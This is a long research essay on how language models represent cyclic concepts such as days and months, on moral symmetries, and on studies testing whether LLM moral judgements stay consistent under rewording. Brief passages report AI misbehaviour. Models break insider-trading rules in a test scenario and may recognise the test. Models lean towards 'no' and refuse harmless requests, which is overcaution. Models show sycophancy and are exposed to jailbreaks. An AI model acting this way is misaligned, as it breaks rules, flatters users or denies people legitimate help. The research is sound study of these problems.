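Calendar arithmetic is modular addition with names in place of numbers. Small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B likewise place the days of the week and the months on circles, in calendar order. To find the circles, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many components with only a few active at once, and then grouped similar components.

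They then asked three models every question of the form "Two days from Monday is" or "Four months from January is", with steps of up to seven days or twelve months.

| Model | Days (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. To test whether the other two models use their circles, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to a different point on its circle and replaced the rest of that word's activations with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the word's activations, so the models use information that the circle carries.

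However, a model can read a month from a circle without using the circle to add. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activations from the problem "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying in the other direction often made it answer 14. The model added using waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suit decimal arithmetic, rather than waves that repeat every 12.

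This method lacks the symmetry of the calendar. On a circle, no month is first or last, but a model that counts past 12 has to convert the result back into a month. Llama answered 82% of the month questions correctly for steps of up to a year, and most of its mistakes were on questions where the count passed December. The addition was often right even when the answer was wrong. Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum in 63% of their attempts on month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, where the sum is 30.

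The circle also seems to have only seven meaningful positions for the days. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts but found that phrases like "notably dusty" cause shifts of similar size. Moving a day halfway towards its neighbour changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. This is evidence against the model having extended the cyclic symmetry to fractions of a day, but not against the symmetry itself, because counting in whole days needs only seven positions.

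### How co-occurrence produces a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such circles form. Their theory starts with word embeddings, which are simple models that give each word a list of numbers based on which words appear near it. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. The score

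M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance. Training makes the dot product of two words' lists approximate their score. If the lists are too short to do this exactly, they keep the strongest eigenvectors of the table M.

Karkada and colleagues found that the score for a pair of months depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March score about the same as June and August. Each row of the table for months is therefore the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, as in the addition tables.

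Four seasons are enough to show the result. Suppose a season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with the opposite season. The eigenvalues are 2.2 for the constant, 0.8 for the two waves that go around once and 0.2 for the alternating wave. A word's coordinate on each wave is the height of the wave (scaled to length 1) times the square root of the eigenvalue. The two waves with eigenvalue 0.8 give these positions:

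| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 |

The seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The constant gives all four the same additional coordinate, and the alternating wave gives each a smaller one, either 0.22 or −0.22. The dot product of spring and autumn is 0.55 − 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.2, as required. The circle stands out because scores fall smoothly with distance, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues after the constant. For months, the faster waves add small ripples.

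The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. The theory also correctly predicts that historical years, which don't repeat, lie on an open curve. But the proofs cover only word embeddings. Language models also use context, so they can distinguish the month of May from the verb "may".

The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the table. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", so these words still reveal where the months belong. In their model of this effect, each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

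P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is largest at zero. If we shift the favourite times of two words by the same amount and average over the whole year, their co-occurrence doesn't change. It therefore depends only on the difference between tᵢ and tⱼ, which is the symmetry that the derivation needs. With thousands of seasonal words, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects the strongest waves.

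### The calendar and the text about it

The symmetry in this account is a distribution symmetry, since it concerns how often words appear together. It resembles the symmetry of the calendar because what people write about the seasons follows the same cycle as the seasons themselves. In this case, a model that learns the statistics of text also learns something true about the world.

The match is incomplete because co-occurrence has no direction. March appears near May exactly as often as May appears near March, so a calendar that ran backwards would produce the same table and the same circle. But two months after March is May, not January, so a model has to learn the direction of time from something else, such as word order or explicit statements. This may partly explain why GPT-2 can have the circles and still fail at the arithmetic.

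The statistics also reflect writers' habits. The days of the week are equally spaced, 51.4 degrees apart on a circle, but Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees in Llama. A more consequential example is the link between skiing and December, which holds in the northern hemisphere but not in New Zealand, where people ski around July. A model that relied on averages over English text would get New Zealand's ski season wrong unless it had also learned how the hemispheres differ.

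Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on text about an invented calendar. The text would state the order of ten fictional months but mention distant months together more often than neighboring ones. Co-occurrence should then arrange the months in the wrong order around the circle. If the model still answered questions about the calendar correctly, including those about pairs of months and intervals that never appeared in training, it would have learned the calendar's rule separately from the statistics of the text.

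## What a symmetry of human values would be

A symmetry of human values, by analogy with rotation, would be a change to a situation or its description that leaves the right judgement the same or alters it in a predictable way. Some people hope that networks will learn such symmetries from human text, as they learned the order of the months. Whether they can do so depends on what the symmetries are, which people disagree about. Anyone can check a model's calendar arithmetic against a calendar, but there is no comparable reference for checking its moral judgements.

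### Concepts and the changes they survive

*Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, an undated blog post, suggests defining a concept by the changes that don't affect whether it applies. A flower is still a flower after someone moves it, looks at it from another side, lets it wilt or replaces all its molecules. If such changes form a group, any function unaffected by them has the same value across each orbit, so the choice of changes determines what the concept can distinguish.

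The post reaches this idea through physics. Far from a system, noise has destroyed all information about it except what each interaction conserves, such as total energy. In mechanics, Noether's theorem links conserved quantities to symmetries, and the post concludes that a good summary of a system and a symmetry of it amount to the same thing. Its author calls this brainstorming. The last step is loose because Noether's theorem concerns the laws of motion, and nobody has written down laws under which being a flower is a conserved quantity.

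The changes after which a flower is still a flower also don't form a group. Wilting has no inverse, and small changes add up. A flower that loses one cell is still a flower, but if losing a cell were an exact symmetry, a flower could lose every cell and still be a flower. Everyday concepts have approximate symmetries that hold only over a limited range of changes.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

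The post builds on the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides his hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to things far away. A gear has an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox.
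- **Human-compatibility:** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** Many kinds of mind, including AI systems, learn and use roughly the same summaries.

If all three are true, a network trained to predict the world will share many of our concepts, and we could use those concepts to tell it what we want. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about quantum fields, so Wentworth expects the things we care about to be natural abstractions.

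He is less sure about human values themselves. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he compared them to the branching patterns of trees, which are properties of a natural abstraction. He gave about a 70% chance that many systems trained for prediction would contain a "simple embedding" of human values, such as a single direction in a network's activations. Even then, he gave only a 10% to 20% chance that further training on human feedback would produce an AI that pursues those values. His overall estimate for this route to alignment was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

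In a comment on a December 2021 post about the hypothesis, Wentworth described the 70% differently, as the chance that the hypothesis holds and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. The 2020 post does refer to values, so the two numbers apply to different claims. Both are personal guesses that predate today's language models.

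A network's recognition of promises could be symmetric under changes of wording and speaker even if its outputs about when someone may break a promise are inconsistent.

### Wording, order and roles

Rewording a case is the least controversial candidate for a moral symmetry. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, treat it as a basic principle of rational choice that preferences shouldn't depend on the description of the options. But people can disagree about which descriptions are equivalent. Suppose a doctor switches off a ventilator at a patient's request. "The doctor let the patient die" and "the doctor killed the patient" refer to the same hand movement and the same death. Someone who judges acts only by their results can treat these as two wordings of one case, but someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die will say they describe different acts.

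Logically equivalent descriptions can also convey different information, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. If 85% of patients survive a treatment, then 15% die, but a speaker chooses which figure to mention. If doctors tend to mention survival when they recommend a treatment, a patient who responds to the wording is using evidence.

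The order in which someone reads two moral cases can reasonably affect their judgment, though it seems just as irrelevant. The first case can draw attention to something that also matters in the second, and changing one's mind for that reason is learning. McKenzie and colleagues also describe an analysis in which rational choices must sometimes depend on earlier ones, because people's values are imprecise. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20. Buying it for $18 is then reasonable, and so is selling it for $12, but doing both loses $6, so someone who has already bought it for $18 should refuse the $12.

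Swapping people's roles is the transformation with the longest history in ethics. The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that anyone who calls an act wrong must also call wrong every act with the same general features, including one done to them. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that from an impartial point of view one person's good counts for no more than another's.

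Duties to one's family show how these ideas differ. Ann's child and Bob's child are both drowning, and Ann has time to save only one. Most people think she may save her own, and many think she must. If we exchange Ann and Bob, along with their children, "Ann should save her own child" becomes "Bob should save his own child". The judgement changes in the matching way, so it is equivariant and meets Hare's requirement. If we exchange only the children and leave Ann as the rescuer, a strictly impartial judge would value both rescues equally, but most people would not. Sidgwick could still defend Ann indirectly, since children generally do better when parents put their own first. Philosophers would disagree about whether a network that treated the two children alike had learned a real moral symmetry or a spurious invariance.

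### Judgements that depend on the wording

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against an unusual Asian disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read the same outcomes described as lives lost.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
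|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

Suppose a network learns to predict the share of people who choose the sure option. A perfect fit outputs 0.72 for one wording and 0.22 for the other. Each output is 0.25 from their mean of 0.47, so the equivariance error is 0.25², or about 0.06, while the training error is zero. A network that ignores the wording has its lowest training error, also about 0.06, when it outputs 0.47 for both. Gradient descent therefore favours the network that breaks the symmetry. For molecules, it favours a network that respects rotation, because the true forces do too.

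Forcing the network to be consistent wouldn't reveal the right answer either, because the 0.47 depends on how often each wording appears in the data. If nine out of ten examples mentioned lives saved, the best consistent prediction would be 0.67, and a narrow majority for the gamble would become a clear majority for the sure option.

Kahneman and Tversky consider translating every version of a problem into one standard form before answering, a remedy that engineers also use to build invariance into networks. But choosing the form is difficult, because a health policy might look different depending on whether we count all deaths, deaths from disease or only deaths from the disease in question.

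It is also unclear how far people want to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky report that respondents who noticed the conflict in their answers were puzzled. They still wanted the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues cite more recent findings that people often don't consider the two answers unreasonable, and that arguments for and against consistency hardly change their views. The problem's wording may contribute, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400.

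### What people say and what they would endorse

A network trained on human answers learns to predict what people say, which may differ from what they would endorse after noticing their inconsistencies, learning the relevant facts and hearing the arguments. In AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the example of people who name kale salad as their favourite food. He suspects they are trying to make a good impression.

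*Alignment By Default* argues that any method of collecting data about what people want is only a proxy for what they want. With enough clean data, a network can predict the answers best by modelling the method itself, including its quirks. Wentworth hoped that noisy data might hide the quirks while leaving the values visible, though he doubted that a suitable level of noise exists. The framing effect is an especially troublesome quirk because it pushes answers in a consistent direction, so more data make it easier to learn.

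Researchers could instead collect judgements that people make after seeing both versions of a problem. This would help where reflection settles the matter, but reflection doesn't always do so. McKenzie and colleagues recall the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. If he has no principle for ranking the two duties, he might answer one way when he thinks about his country and another when he thinks about his mother, and neither answer would be a mistake. A network would then have no single reflective judgement to learn.

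Some philosophers doubt that AI should be aligned with human preferences. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, cite humanity's moral record as a reason to think that such alignment could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They argue that any solution must address the possibility that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that undermine them. Favouring one's own child is an obvious candidate. Selection would have produced that preference whether or not it was right, so its popularity may be weak evidence in its favour.

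### The analogy with mathematics and physics

The rotations of a molecule form an exact group. Exchanges of people do too, at least formally, since swapping Ann and Bob twice restores the original story. Rewordings don't form a group, because twenty successive paraphrases can each be almost faithful and still end with a different meaning, and because nobody can recover the details that a summary leaves out. Rewording is thus the hardest moral symmetry to define exactly, though it is the most widely accepted, while the exchange of roles is easy to define but disputed.

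Physics also supplies facts that don't depend on the dataset, so researchers could recognize the standard alignment of the molecules in QM9 as a peculiarity of the data. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that are similarly independent of opinion. Others think moral truth depends on people's attitudes, in which case surveys measure part of what makes a judgement correct. Even then, people can misreport their attitudes or reason badly from them, and there is no separate instrument for checking their answers.

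Engineers can complete a molecule's orbit by rotating it, because they know the energy label still applies. They can just as easily exchange the two children in Ann's story, but to label the new version they have to decide whether the symmetry holds. If they copy the old label, they build one side of the dispute into the data. Without such augmentation, the data cover moral orbits unevenly. Accounts of a war may come mostly from the winning side, and some dilemmas are so rare that few people have written about them. Perin and Deny's networks mostly failed on a single missing pose, even though the rule for rotation was simple and exact.

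Finally, measuring an equivariance error requires knowing how the right answer should change. Physicists agree on this for molecules, but people disagree about whether Ann's obligation should stay the same when the children trade places. Researchers can avoid the dispute by testing only changes that everyone considers irrelevant, such as replacing one ordinary name with another. A network that fails such a test is faulty on almost any moral view. Passing shows much less, because networks with opposite moral views could both pass, and so could one that called every act permissible.

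### Agreement between networks

Without an accepted test, agreement between independently trained networks might serve as a substitute. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made an influential case for such agreement with the platonic representation hypothesis, in which a network's "representation" is its features. They wrote that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", a claim that *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes and criticizes. Huh and colleagues compared this to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of the real world. If they are right, features that many networks share could reflect the world and not just one dataset.

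One of their main measures used 1,024 pictures with captions. It found the ten pictures most similar to each picture, based on an image network's features, and the ten captions most similar to its caption, based on a language model's features. The score is the share of these neighbours that match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more items to choose neighbours from, and the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of networks that process the same kind of data stayed about as similar as before.

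The reason has to do with symmetry, since the networks ignore different changes. When searching a large collection for a match to a picture of a car, an image network may find another car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Both match the picture to a car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but organize the details differently.

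Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many similarity scores rise with the number of features in a network, even if the features of the two networks are unrelated. Searching through more pairs of layers for the best match also raises the score. The researchers estimated these effects by shuffling which inputs belonged together, and when they corrected for them, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues consider even this match coarse, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand items are a broad neighbourhood.

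Some of the similarity may come from how engineers build and train networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had more similar features than trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and text statistics. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, since training could replace one kind of similarity with another, but it does show that a high similarity score needn't reflect anything learned about the world. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and the objective determine which aspects of their features networks reliably share.

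Networks also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company. Shared training data could explain this, but so could especially tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

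The disease problem shows how training on shared data would give networks the same artifact. If every network learns from people who prefer the sure option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, every network will learn to change its answer with the wording. The networks would agree because they had all learned something true about people, but their agreement wouldn't show that the wording should matter, no matter how many networks were trained on the same kind of text.

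*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post, compares such agreement to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, evolved a different shape. Networks may likewise share a concept because they had similar data and training, and lose it when either changes. Image classifiers recognize apples in ordinary photographs much as people do, yet a barely visible change to the pixels can make them classify an apple as a toaster.

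The post applies this to the concept of goodness that a language model learns from human text. The model's concept might match ours in nearly all familiar cases and still differ from it when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. The author doesn't know whether goodness is fragile in this way. One commenter guesses that different kinds of agents wouldn't all arrive at the human concept of good, but says it may be a natural abstraction for a system whose task is to predict humans.

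## Tests of language models' moral judgements under changes that should not matter

Researchers can check whether a language model contradicts itself on moral dilemmas, even though these have no answer key. They ask a question, change one feature that shouldn't affect the answer, and ask again.

### Inaction and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When the best overall result conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias.

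In a second experiment, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings but the choices stayed the same. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so the wording could reverse their advice. GPT-4o was the exception in the study's preprint. People had no such lean. Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The 491 people in that experiment did not show them strongly, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

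A fourth experiment compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The results suggest that the biases come from this fine-tuning rather than from the text the models first learned to predict. The experiment does not show which part of the fine-tuning is responsible, because chatbot training teaches many things at once. One plausible source is a habit of declining risky requests, since declining means both saying "no" and doing nothing.

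An example from Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, helps to tell the two biases apart. A driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend waits for the driver's word. In the other the friend will go ahead unless the driver steps in. Each version allows two opposite questions:

| The friend will | Question to the driver | Wants the deer put down | Always prefers inaction | Always answers "no" |
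|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | Will you ask your friend to do it? | yes | no | no |
| wait | Will you hold back from asking? | no | yes | no |
| go ahead | Will you stop your friend? | no | no | no |
| go ahead | Will you let your friend do it? | yes | yes | no |

Someone who wants the deer put down must change their answer when only one of the default and the question is reversed, and keep it when both are. This is equivariance under a group of two independent switches. A judge who always prefers inaction changes their answer whenever the question is reversed, whatever the default, and one who always answers "no" never changes it. Each of these three patterns corresponds to a different one of the group's four irreps, so a researcher who asks all four versions of the question can measure each pattern separately. Always answering "no" is indefensible, but someone might defend the preference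 for inaction because they think causing a death is worse than allowing one.

Lee and colleagues asked only two questions per dilemma, like the first and third in the table. Inaction is the "no" answer to both, so their measure of omission bias includes any bias towards "no". They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas, had GPT-5 write the two versions of each, and kept 218 on which simulated philosophers from five schools disagreed. The table shows how some of the 13 models answered.

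| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

In all three families that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model said "no" to both questions less often. But the choice of dilemmas inflates the rates. The eight models in the main experiment averaged 30% on the 218 contested dilemmas but about 17% on a random sample of all the usable ones.

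Asking the eight models to reason step by step cut the average rate of double "no" from 30.0% to 14.0%, but double "yes" rose from 6.2% to 14.3%, so consistent answers rose only from 63.7% to 71.7%. The average lean towards inaction disappeared, but more than a quarter of the pairs of answers were still contradictory. Individual models still leaned in opposite directions. Gemma 3 27B's bias reversed with reasoning, and it said "yes" to both questions 23.4% of the time and "no" to both only 3.7% of the time.

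Other instructions made double "no" more common. The rate rose to 40.4% when the models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. It rose to 56.7% when they had to answer and then imagine the situation with the default reversed, even though this comparison should expose the inconsistency. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that commits to an answer early goes on to justify it. Stating a general moral principle first, however, lowered the rate to 20.7%.

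### Telling a bias from noise

Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so some answers flip by chance, as with the renamed math problems. Researchers can attribute disagreement to the wording only if it exceeds the disagreement between repeated runs of the same question.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged every original post three times to measure how much its verdicts varied without any edits. Verdicts on the same post differed in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly within this variation between runs.

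Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, well above the noise. In these versions, another model retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual jargon. It is less clear that this change should make no difference, because people describing their own quarrels have a reason to make themselves look good, and a careful reader might trust a neutral account more. Some of the changes among the five possible verdicts were also small, such as from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is at fault".

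The format of the task seemed to matter even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, and where the instructions appeared. Verdicts under these formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 24.3%, because it comes from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each main verdict. That sample probably had a larger share of cases in which nobody was at fault, where verdicts were most likely to flip in the main experiment.

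Random errors should turn consistent pairs of answers into double "no" about as often as double "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 17.9% of one and 0.5% of the other in the test with the deer, which can't be noise. Grok 4.3 gave similar amounts of both, so its inconsistencies could be random or could come from opposite biases on different dilemmas. Repeating each question would distinguish these two explanations.

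Repeating a prompt on a single day may not be enough. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to a classic dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same model and prompt. A researcher who had tested one wording in the first week and another in the second would have found a large framing effect that didn't exist. Mixing the wordings in one session avoids this.

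### Rewording, names and languages

Early studies found that trivial details of format could change language models' moral judgements. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" alone changed the models' judgements. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences no longer held.

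Newer models seem much steadier when only the wording changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without reasoning. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings of a dilemma in at least nine of ten pairs. But with only ten pairs, a model that scored nine could have a true agreement rate as low as about 70%.

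The same study also changed the demographic group of a person in each story. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of ten sets of stories and GPT-5.5 in two. With reasoning, each did so in one. Reasoning may help, but the improvement was only two sets for DeepSeek-V3.1 and one for GPT-5.5. In a much larger experiment, Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials to test how nine models treated people with different protected attributes, such as race or gender, in four dilemmas. All nine had significant biases, and the preferred groups varied with the model and the dilemma.

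Exchanging the narrator is closer to the exchange of roles in Hare's test of moral consistency. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues gave models conflicts from the forum, each told from both sides. The models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. A model that does this is neither invariant nor equivariant, since reversing the roles should also reverse the blame.

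A model may give consistent answers because it recognizes the test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models on a well-known scenario in which an AI share trader can profit from inside information. Rewording the scenario strongly affected whether four of the models broke the rules. The effect size exceeded 0.53 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for changes to the company's name. Three others, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never broke the rules in 27,000 altered trials. They may reliably refuse insider trading, or they may have learned in training to refuse this published scenario. Testing them on a new scenario with the same temptation in a different line of work would help distinguish these explanations.

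Tests that translate the question have produced mixed results. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and found that a model's preferences varied with the language of the question. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and its smaller version ranked outcomes very similarly in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. These findings can both be true, because a model that makes the easy comparisons the same way in every language, such as ranking a fall in poverty above a free kayak, will have highly correlated rankings even if it treats a few close moral choices differently in each.

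### From choices to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices fit a single scale of value. They presented 500 outcomes in pairs, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

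They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 69% and a gap of 1 gives 84%, if the square root equals 1. A computer searches for the utilities that best match the observed choices.

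Suppose a model prefers saving a person in country P to saving one in country Q 69% of the time, and prefers saving the person in Q to receiving a kayak 84% of the time. The gaps are 0.5 and 1, so the gap between saving the person in P and receiving the kayak should be 1.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the person in P 93% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no single scale fits its choices well.

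By this standard, larger models were more coherent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same trend when models chose between real tasks instead of describing what they would prefer. It also cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' choices. However, coherence does not guarantee invariance, because a model could rank every outcome without a cycle and still produce a different cycle-free ranking when the question changes.

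To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

with separate values of a and b for each country. They then calculated how many people in one country had the same utility as one person in another. For GPT-4o, about ten people in the United States were worth one in Japan.

This number depends heavily on a, which measures how strongly the number of people saved affects the model's choices. In the example above, where the gap between P and Q is 0.5, one person in P is worth e^0.5, or about 1.6, people in Q if a is 1 for both countries. If a is 0.2, one person in P is worth e^2.5, or about 12. In both cases, the model chooses one person in P over one in Q 69% of the time. But with the smaller a, it would choose to save ten people over one in the same country only about 68% of the time. A large exchange rate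 can therefore come from a mild preference between countries combined with a weak preference for saving more people. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether the fitted utilities rise with the number of people saved, which is a useful check on this.

The wording is also ambiguous because the prompt describes the options as observations and asks which implied state of the world the model prefers. News that doctors saved ten people from a disease also implies that ten people had it. If the disease is rare in one country and common in another, the news is more alarming in the first, and a model could prefer the news from the second without valuing its people more.

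### A neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the unequal weights came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

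Five models were similarly unstable when answering opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often moved their answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A claim that a model shares one country's values could therefore depend on the questionnaire's layout.

*Utility Engineering* reports, in an appendix on option order, that when a choice was close, some models always answered "A", or always "B", whichever order the options came in. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of position by turning "always A" into 50–50, and the fitted utilities then predicted the models' other choices much better. The better predictions don't prove indifference, because a model with a weak preference and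 a stronger habit of answering "A" would also come out as 50–50.

Averaging over order also doesn't answer Khan and colleagues' main objection. GPT-4o's preference between countries remained after averaging and disappeared only when the model could decline to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly. On their view, chatbot training taught the model to give the neutral answer, and the forced choices reveal its underlying preferences. On the other view, the forced choices only break ties, like a shopper's habit of taking the left of two identical tins.

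An unequal choice with a neutral option would distinguish between these views better than either experiment did. If GPT-4o really weighs one person in Japan as heavily as ten in the United States, it should save one person in Japan over five in the United States, but if it uses country only to break ties, it should save the five. The result might also depend on whether the model reasons before answering, since the exchange rates seem to move much closer to equality when it does.

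### Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two methods for training a model not to change its answers for bad reasons. The methods are meant to reduce sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to please the user, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get the model to comply.

Both methods start from a plain prompt and a version with an irrelevant cue added, such as the user's opinion. One trains the model to give the same output to the second prompt as it gave to the first, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations. Neither needs a person to write the correct answer, because the model's response to the plain prompt serves as the target. Engineers can therefore produce new training data whenever the model changes.

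Matching the outputs protected better against jailbreaks, but matching the activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. A harmless request can closely resemble a harmful one, and a model that refused both would have a spurious invariance, much as the digit classifiers trained with an invariance penalty became less sensitive to changes of every kind. The choice between the methods may therefore involve a trade-off between ignoring changes that only disguise a harmful request and noticing changes that make a request harmless.

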